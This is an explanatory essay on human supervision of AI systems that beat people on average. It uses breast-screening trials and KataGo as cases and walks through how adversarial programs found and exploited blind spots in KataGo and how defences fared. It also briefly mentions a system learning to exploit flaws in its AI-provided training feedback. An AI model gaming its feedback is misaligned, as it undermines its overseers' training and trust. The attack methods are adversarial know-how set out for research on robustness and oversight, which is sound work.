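# Human supervision of AI that outperforms people on average

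## The question and the terms it needs

Human supervision of an AI system means that a person can check, stop or change the system's decisions. Laws usually call this "human oversight", and many laws and guidelines require it for high-stakes decisions such as court rulings, loans and student grades. The requirement is easy to defend while people do the task better than the system, but harder once the system makes fewer mistakes than the person whose job is to correct it.

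Breast screening is close to that point. In the United Kingdom, two experts look at every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The EDITH trial, which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, compares this practice with two ways of adding AI. In one, the software checks a scan after an expert has looked at it, in case the expert missed a cancer. In the other, the software first rates the likelihood of cancer, then one expert checks low-rated scans and two check high-rated ones. According to the trial's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the AI finds cancer in a mammogram as accurately as a human expert, yet at least two experts will make the final decisions. Imperial College London's announcement of related research, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, reports that the software performs as well as radiologists or better.

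Suppose the software is right more often than a radiologist. The UK government, in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, already expects the technology to let one specialist complete the screening instead of two, which could free hundreds of radiologists and other staff for other work. If the health service can drop the second reader, the same reasoning seems to let it drop the first. But Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, has pointed to the awkward case in which the reader believes a scan is clear and the software flags a cancer. Somebody has to decide which judgment prevails, and the software's better average does not by itself settle that for the scan in question.

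### Autonomy, teams and supervision

A machine has autonomy over a decision when it decides and acts without a person approving or watching that individual decision. In a human-machine team, a person and a machine both contribute to the same decision. The hope that such a team will beat either member alone owes much to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's observation about the game, which *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applied to military systems.

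A member of such a team may or may not have the job of supervising the AI. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines supervision broadly, as at least one person supervising the system, typically with the authority to influence what it does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly. Their supervisor monitors the system and intervenes where needed to reduce risk, which requires enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. They distinguish three things a supervisor might achieve, in rising order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, spotting and overriding individual errors, and relying on the system selectively enough that the pair outperforms either alone. Overriding a system that is working normally and is usually right requires a theory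 about who is better on average, whereas taking over from one that has plainly broken down does not.

It also matters where the supervisor's opinion comes from. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people who form a judgement alongside the machine from people who form it through the machine. A radiologist can look at the image, consider the patient's history and reach a view without the software. A surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue through an augmented-reality display could not reach the same view with the display switched off, and so is a poor independent check on it. One intermediate case they describe is a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that they have absorbed its way of assessing risk, and draw on it even when overriding an alert.

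A simple way to tell forms of supervision apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the machine needs approval before each action, it doesn't act, and Baum and Laux call the person a "gate". If the person watches and can stop the machine, the action goes ahead, and the person is a "switch". If the person reviews decisions afterwards, the action has already taken effect, and the reviewer can only alter later ones, for instance by changing the settings or retraining the system. The length of the delay doesn't affect the classification. If a clinic holds back a day's results until a doctor has gone through them, Baum and Laux class this with watching, because the doctor can still stop each one.

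One machine can combine all of these. In their example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm a lane change, which makes the driver a gate. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so the driver can at most set limits in advance, such as the distance at which the brakes engage.

Much of the literature instead uses the terms human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. According to the book, approval gives the tightest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. Monitoring keeps the machine's speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing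 overall results works at any volume, but harm to an individual is discovered late. The book advises layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people. It considers it impossible to approve every action of an AI agent that plans and acts through a long task.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a finer division, into ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything unaided, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person. The levels apply separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so screening software may analyse a scan by itself and still leave a doctor to decide what to do next. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level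 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the other eight, because it is where the machine becomes able to act without the person.

They also conclude, contrary to common usage, that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is a necessary part of the process but is not supervising it. Approval is supervision only when the person is able and prepared to refuse.

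### Average performance, worst-case performance and blind spots

Average performance is how well a system does over the usual mix of cases. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the cases hardest for it, including those an opponent picks. Gleave, McLean and colleagues drew this contrast in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), after finding that programs stronger than any professional at the board game Go could lose to an amateur who knew their weakness.

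A high average accuracy can hide consistent failure on a rare kind of case. If one scan in a thousand is of a certain kind and the software misreads all of them, its overall accuracy is only a tenth of a percentage point lower than if it read them all correctly. A test on two thousand ordinary scans would include about two of that kind, and two errors would look like bad luck.

A class of cases like this is a blind spot: the system errs on it systematically, usually with high confidence, and its makers have not noticed. Researchers who study image classifiers have a formal version. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), *f* is the model, *D* a collection of images and *p* a measure of performance, such as the share of true instances that the model finds. A set of images Ψ within *D* is a blind spot if its members share something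 that a person can recognise and if

*p*(*f*, Ψ) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* \ Ψ),

that is, if the model does far worse on Ψ than on everything else in the collection.

The cases must share something a person can recognise because this helps people predict further failures. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a model that has trouble with pictures of tennis rackets without people. Anyone who knows that its accuracy is 35% on all such pictures can predict where it will fail next. Knowing that its accuracy is 30% on a particular batch of twenty images is much less useful. The formal definition does not require the model's makers to be unaware of the problem, but their unawareness is essential to the question of supervision, because if they already knew about the problem, the supervisor would have nothing to find.

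Many of a strong system's failures are random errors or known limitations rather than blind spots. Random errors fall on cases with nothing in common, so nobody can predict what kind of scan the system will misread. A known limitation is as systematic as a blind spot, but the makers have found it. If software reads scans of women with breast implants badly and its makers warn of this in the manual, the clinic can send all such scans straight to a radiologist.

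The cases can also change. If a hospital buys a new scanner or the screening programme starts to invite younger women, the software receives images unlike those it learned from, and its accuracy may drop even though nobody has altered the software. Gaube and colleagues list such "model drift" among the risks that supervision should address. They give the task to people who watch performance across many cases and can have the system retrained, since the person handling a single scan cannot easily see the drift. In practice the categories overlap. A change in the mix of cases can make a rare class common and so expose a blind spot that was there from the start, and an opponent who knows of the blind spot can cause that change on purpose.

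### The argument in five premises

The case for supervising a machine that outperforms people can now be put as five premises.

1. A system that is better than people on average is still worse than they are on some cases.
2. Self-play (training a program by having it play against copies of itself) and the makers' own tests do not find all of these cases.
3. A person's errors fall on other cases than the machine's.
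4. The person can tell which cases the machine has got wrong.
5. The errors that the person catches are worth more than the good decisions that the person spoils and the time that the checking takes.

Little of the dispute is about premise 1, because a single class of cases is enough to make it true. Premise 2 matters because if the makers knew every class of cases the software handles badly, they could fix it or write a rule that sends those cases to a person, and no supervisor would need to watch for unexpected errors. The remaining premises are easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. Suppose each scan has two possible answers, and out of a thousand scans the software misjudges 50 and a radiologist misjudges 80. If the radiologist's 80 errors include all 50 of the software's, the radiologist can never correct the software and can only add errors by overruling it.

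If the two sets of errors do not overlap at all, which is the best case under premise 3, the radiologist and the software disagree on 130 scans, and the radiologist is right on 50 of them. A radiologist who insisted on every disagreement would remove the software's 50 errors but add 80 new ones, leaving patients worse off than with the software alone. To improve on the software, the radiologist must therefore choose well when to insist. If the radiologist overrules the software on 30 of the 50 scans it got wrong and 20 of the 80 it got right, the total falls from 50 errors to 40. Whether ten fewer errors justify reading a thousand scans depends on which errors they are, since a missed cancer does more harm than a needless recall.

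Defenders of supervision often argue that people decide better than AI in unusual situations. The workshop instructions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) present participants with this argument and the objection that organisations only use an AI system if it is very good at its task, which makes its errors very difficult for a supervisor to detect. On this view, the supervisor won't know when to step in, even if the machine has blind spots and a person who looked at those cases afresh would judge them correctly. Blind spots are harder to detect than ordinary errors because the machine's high confidence gives no hint that anything is wrong.

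How much premise 4 requires depends on the form of supervision. Someone who approves each action must at least look at each case, while someone who watches the system must notice a bad action in time to intervene. Someone reviewing a year of decisions may see a pattern that no single case reveals, but by then the people in those cases have already been harmed. The argument can therefore succeed for one form of supervision and fail for another, even with the same machine and the same people.

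Premise 5 faces an objection about time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose AI. An officer using a narrow tool only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a familiar context. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis, so checking it seriously uses up the time, attention and expertise that the police hoped to save. On this view, an organisation must give up most of the saving to do most of the checking. The argument is strongest where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, and weaker where a person can confirm an answer at a glance. Gaube and colleagues add that supervisors can introduce their own errors and biases, and that a badly designed arrangement leaves a person responsible for harm they could not prevent.

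Two further arguments for supervision do not rest on these premises. The first, about goals, is that a machine may skillfully pursue an objective its makers did not intend. Gleave and colleagues describe how this could happen when one AI system provides the feedback that trains another and the trained system learns to exploit flaws in that feedback. A person who can stop such a machine may be valuable even if they are no better than it at the task. The second argument is about responsibility. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the roles a person can play in an automated decision and distinguishes correcting errors from justification, dignity and accountability. Someone refused a bank loan may want a person to give the reasons and answer for them, even if that person would not have made the decision more accurate.

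## How self-play left a blind spot in Go programs

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, has the best-documented blind spot of any system stronger than every human player. The case bears on the first two premises, that a system can beat people on average and still fail where they would not, and that neither self-play nor its makers' tests find every such failure. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for more than three years before researchers found a way to beat it almost every time, using a method simple enough for a person to learn.

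### Stones, groups and capture

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once and can only place one stone at a time.

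A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Before counting, people usually agree on which stones could no longer escape capture and remove these "dead" stones. Programs playing each other skip that step and count the board as it stands.

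### How KataGo learns

David Wu created KataGo and described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Its core is a neural network that takes in a board position and puts out two main things: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first searches, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each search step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every fork taking the move *c* with the highest value of

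*V*(*c*) + 1.1 · *P*(*c*) · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions already examined beyond that move, *P*(*c*) is the probability that the network gives to the move, *N*(*c*) is the number of times the search has gone through it, and Σ*N* is the total of these counts for all moves from the same position. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the right-hand term favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly explored. Both terms depend on the network, so if it misjudges a kind of position, the search makes the same error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

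KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had preferred, and its estimates of winning towards the actual results. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. The main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. A new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own computers.

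Self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that their copy of KataGo played like a weak professional without search, passed the best human at around 128 search steps per move, and at 512 steps was rated more than 600 points above the top-ranked player. They got these figures by chaining together results between different programs, which assumes that if player A beats player B, and B beats C, then A will also beat C.

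A match in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a head start of two stones, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. The newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, valued that head start at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Even with these advantages, many in the Go world had thought a single win would be a success for Shin.

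### Why self-play was expected to remove weaknesses

Self-play gives a program an opponent that improves exactly as fast as it does. If one copy has a weakness, the other can win by exploiting it, and the losses push the network to correct the error. Theory supports this up to a point. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that no opponent can exploit, called a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. Wang and colleagues note that self-play provably converges to such an equilibrium in idealised versions where, roughly, each player keeps finding the best reply to everything its opponent has done so far.

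Real training is less thorough. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts out always playing rock and trains against its own latest version. It learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Every version beats the one before, so each would pass a test like KataGo's 200 games, but the program never gets better. Relations like this, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are called non-transitive.

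Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues gave a reason to think that this matters little for strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), they proposed that the strategies of a game people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling strength and narrows towards the tip, where outcomes depend almost entirely on skill rather than style.

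Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of this by showing that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In their proof, each strategy uses its first stones to spell out its own number, reads its opponent's number from the opponent's stones, looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. This method can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous circle. No sensible player would use such a strategy, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them all in the wide middle.

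The narrowing towards the tip is a hypothesis, but they had experimental evidence for it. For most of the games they studied, they generated about a thousand computer players of different strengths and recorded who beat whom. The largest circles appeared at middling strength, though their Go board was only three by three. Records of human games show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most circles among players rated between 1300 and 1700, far below master level, and *JiangJun* (2023) reported a similar structure in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If the pattern also held for the strongest Go programs, KataGo might have gone through such circles early in training but would have left them behind long ago.

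Self-play can also fail without any circle, because a program learns only from the positions that its copies reach. If neither copy heads for a certain kind of position, no game will expose the network's errors there. In a two-player coin-collecting game described in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a program that scored 240 when playing with its own copy scored 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. The score fell because the program had come to rely on both players moving clockwise around each other, as its copy always did, rather than because the partner simply refused to collect coins.

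KataGo's training partly protects against this by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities, so that the search tries unexpected moves. But an occasional odd move rarely leads to a position that requires dozens of odd moves made as part of one plan.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues looked for such positions with an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. They call the program the adversary and its opponent the victim. During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Before and between moves, however, it could run the victim's network on any position and see the output, though it had no access to the network's internal settings.

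The adversary used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, with three changes to the training. First, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats, so any weakness remained long enough for the adversary to find it. Second, it learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Third, its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it planned against the moves KataGo would make. KataGo's search predicts replies with its own network, which works in self-play because the opponent is a copy of itself.

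Wang and colleagues' adversary started out playing at random, and it would have learned nothing useful from losing every game to a strong opponent. They therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved it to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games.

The adversary first learned to exploit passing. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo had firm control. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over. The adversary passed too, and the board was scored as it stood. Because of the scattered stones, KataGo got no points for the large areas around them, so it lost. This happened in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by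 86.

A Go player might object that KataGo had won by human standards, since two people would have removed the scattered stones before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the computer rules and was set to use them, with the options for human-style play switched off. Still, the flaw was shallow, and the attack no longer worked when KataGo used 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, after which the adversary lost every game. But in some rare positions passing is the only good move, and the patched KataGo had to play a bad one.

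### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, and the adversary learned a quite different attack. It builds a small group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. This removes so many stones that it usually decides the game. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers work, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points.

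The attack also works on KataGo without the patch. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 600 search steps per move and varied KataGo's allowance:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, but 72% is far more than any person could achieve by ordinary play.

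More search helped KataGo. In ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 steps of search, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the adversary had also adapted. When KataGo used ten million steps, its fatal mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six when it searched less, so it had to search further ahead to detect the mistake. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion steps in five positions that it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

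The adversary was a weak Go player overall, even though training it used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, which is a lot for an attack. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ended up with a beginner's rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. This circle includes one of the strongest players in the world. Czarnecki and colleagues put strategies that beat one another in a circle on the same level, so their method would put KataGo, the adversary and Wang on one level if applied to those three alone. This doesn't overturn their data, because the computer players they generated had not trained to beat one particular opponent, and the people in the chess records were mostly trying to play well against whoever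 they met. The spinning top may describe the opponents a strong player normally faces but be of little use for predicting how it will fare against one built to beat it.

### Why KataGo was so confident

In games that it went on to lose, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, the estimate was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74 and took more than a hundred moves to do it. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the team's Go expert, people who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

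Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online introduction to the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a group that forms a large ring, the total can go round again and count the same liberties two or three times, making a ring close to capture look safe.

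Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. As evidence, the misjudgement goes away if someone edits the position to break the ring, even when the tactics are otherwise unchanged. Wang and colleagues also found positions in which changing the colour of one stone hardly affected the true state of the game but drastically changed the network's evaluation. However, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a later program was also vulnerable even though it used a different type of network, a vision transformer, so convolution cannot be the whole cause.

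Wu's account also explains why self-play had not corrected the error. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails only on such rings is therefore rarely wrong, and a more complicated method would have won almost no extra games in training. This suggests that the failure came more from a lack of these positions in training than from self-play cycling between strategies, although Wang's team regarded the relative roles of self-play and network design as an open question.

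### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a team member one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without any help from a computer. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, Mezha.Media reported.

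Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that had also learned by self-play. Even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary won these games while still predicting its opponent's replies as though it faced KataGo. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand while it searched 100,000 steps per move. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

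The former world champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) quotes him as saying that deliberately foolish-looking play can beat the best programs even when they start nine stones ahead, and that knowing this in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. The nine stones match Pelrine's result. The claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since later programs built along the same lines have the flaw, but Ke never had the chance to test it.

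### How much the flaw matters in ordinary play

Go players already knew that programs had weaknesses. Early ones misread ladders, a zigzag chase that beginners learn in their first lessons, and misplayed some complicated openings. Wu dealt with both in KataGo by adding special code or extra training examples. The ring was different because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had ever exploited it, even though many people used KataGo to practise and to analyse their games. Those people were mostly trying to play well, and good play rarely leads to a large ring in danger.

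For the same reason, the flaw makes almost no difference to most users. A professional can still trust KataGo to review a tournament game.

A rare failure can become common if someone gains from causing it. Wang and colleagues mention automated financial trading as a field where similar failures could be disastrous. A rival who discovered a weakness in a trading system could exploit it repeatedly. In medical screening, nobody designs tumours to confuse the software, so a blind spot does harm only as often as the confusing cases happen to occur. That can still affect many people in a large programme. A type of scan that makes up one in a thousand would appear about 660 times among 660,000 women.

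It is also uncertain how far the result applies outside Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it was superhuman by a wide margin and had faced an opponent throughout its training. Training without an opponent does less to correct weaknesses of this kind. KataGo is therefore good evidence that excellent average performance does not rule out gross errors, but much weaker evidence of how many such errors another system has.

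The flaw is evidence of both the value and the limits of human supervision. The people who saw the danger to the ring were right where KataGo was wrong, and catching such errors is a supervisor's job. But years of human use had not revealed the flaw, and finding it took a program and about a million training games. After the researchers found it, Wu could begin adding such positions to KataGo's training, with mixed success.

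Wang and colleagues also did not test whether a person watching KataGo, with no warning about rings, would have stepped in. That person would have seen the program report a 99% chance of winning while it left a group in danger. Strong programs often ignore threats that turn out to be harmless and play moves that look wrong to experts but aren't. *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reported that KataGo's third move in the first game of the 2026 match took Shin completely by surprise. Shin said the move had wiped out all the preparation for the game, and KataGo went on to win despite the two-stone handicap. A supervisor who had overruled that move because it looked strange would probably have made KataGo's play worse.

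## Whether more training and testing removes blind spots

Once the attack on KataGo was public, its developer could try to train the flaw away. If this works in general, premise 2 is much weaker, because each blind spot lasts only until someone finds it, and a careful developer can look for the rest before release. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the attack, tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each of three defences. They counted a program as robust if it makes no losing mistakes that a person would avoid and if nobody can use little compute to train an attacker that reliably beats it.

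Go seemed a favourable place to try removing blind spots through more training and testing, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the ring attack is simple enough that a person can explain the defence to a novice.

### Three defences and what beat them

Wu defended KataGo by adding examples of the attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more variants. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that program, it won 92% of games. This further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence. The attacker still captured rings, but of a slightly different kind. Wu added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, and another attacker then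 learned to beat the May 2024 network by making the ring larger.

Tseng and colleagues also restarted an attacker from an early stage of its training to encourage it to explore. This attacker found an unrelated flaw. In this "gift attack", KataGo plays two stones for no benefit and the attacker captures them. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A group of the attacker's stones that should have died therefore survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves it forbids. But the rule so rarely affects the best move that the network may have learned to ignore it.

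For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was self-play to preserve its ordinary skill. The final KataGo beat the first eight attackers but was still vulnerable to two others that captured rings. One was the ninth attacker, which had used 26% as much computing power in training as KataGo. The other was a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much and had never played the intermediate versions.

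The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which Wu had suspected of causing the flaw, with a vision transformer. Every layer of a vision transformer can directly relate distant points on the board. The new program won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page by the same team, puts it just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 search steps per move. With twice as much search, it lost 78% of its games against an attacker retrained to beat it.

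| Defence | Attack | Program's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
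| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network plays above human level with only 64 search steps, so every attack on it in the table beat a superhuman player.

The defences still helped. With 4,096 steps of search, the undefended KataGo lost 97% of its games to the original attacker, while the December 2023 network lost 65% to its new attacker. The gift attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, and the fresh attacker's win rate stalled at 4% against 4,096 steps of search, after the equivalent of about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

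The attacks also became harder for people to carry out. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's pages, reports that Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions by hand, failed more than 20 times before managing the first retrained ring attack. Pelrine could repeat the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. But the larger ring attack worked against the December 2023 network, searching 4,096 steps per move, on Pelrine's third attempt.

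Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round contest, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The alternative is a program that learns more from each example. People see only subtle differences between the ring attacks and find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo learned to resist each kind without learning what they had in common.

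### The developer's reply and later repairs

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the extra examples mostly work, and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considers this an unsolved research problem. A fight around a ring can involve different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes, and three or four groups at once. These features combine in so many ways that some configuration will always be missing from the training games. Wu adds that people can usually grasp the key idea from a few examples.

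*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2025) offers another partial repair, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 existing games by the original attacker, the probability of a successful ring attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same million human games. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried also did well against that attacker, or at least much better than the undefended KataGo, but did worse against an attacker trained to beat it.

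KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that complicated fights are now misread less often, but it does not mention rings. The updates on KataGo's training site, which run to April 2026, announce stronger networks but no fix for the flaw. The site rates the networks by having them play one another, in more than two million games so far, and warns that this may slightly inflate the ratings. Such games measure progress well but will not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none of them exploits.

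### Nim, where the right move is always known

Nobody can list all of KataGo's errors, because nobody knows the best move in every Go position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) therefore trained programs to play Nim, a game with a complete mathematical solution. The programs were in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose method KataGo extends. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

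The solution is a sum called the nim-sum. Write the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of 8s, 4s, 2s and 1s, and put a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. If the result is all zeros, the player to move will lose against correct play. If not, that player can win by making it all zeros. One of Zhou and Riis's test positions has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

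| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

To win, the player must change the digits in the 8s, 2s and 1s columns of a single heap. Only the heap of 9 contains an 8 to remove. Changing its digits from 1001 to 0010 leaves 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from that heap.

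The trained program gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1. The opponent can then remove the heap of 3, leaving two matching pairs, and win by copying each of the program's moves in the matching heap. Search did not correct this mistake, because it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, as KataGo's search does. Of more than four million simulations, only about nine (0.00021%) went through the winning move.

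The same program played well from the start of the game. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the correct move, removing the heap of 9. Zhou and Riis use this contrast to distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An "expert" finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. KataGo is clearly not an expert, and the ring attack shows that it is not quite a champion either, because its opponent can also steer the game.

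The network did worse on larger boards. Its judgement of who was winning was right about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. Two further experiments suggest that the arithmetic was the obstacle. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each five-heap position separately, the program found the best move about twice as often. When they gave each player their own heaps, so that the best strategy was simply to take one counter at a time, the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

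Nim is a harsh test because a player who cannot see one of the heaps knows nothing about who is winning, whereas part of a Go board usually gives some indication. Zhou and Riis also used a small network and do not say that the method could never master Nim. But similar lapses occur in more ordinary games. They describe a chess position from a game between two leading programs. Leela Chess Zero, a program trained by self-play, examined more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves that a conventional chess program would typically find almost at once. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis concludes that impressive performance does not prove that a system has learned the principle behind a task.

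### Training with perfect answers

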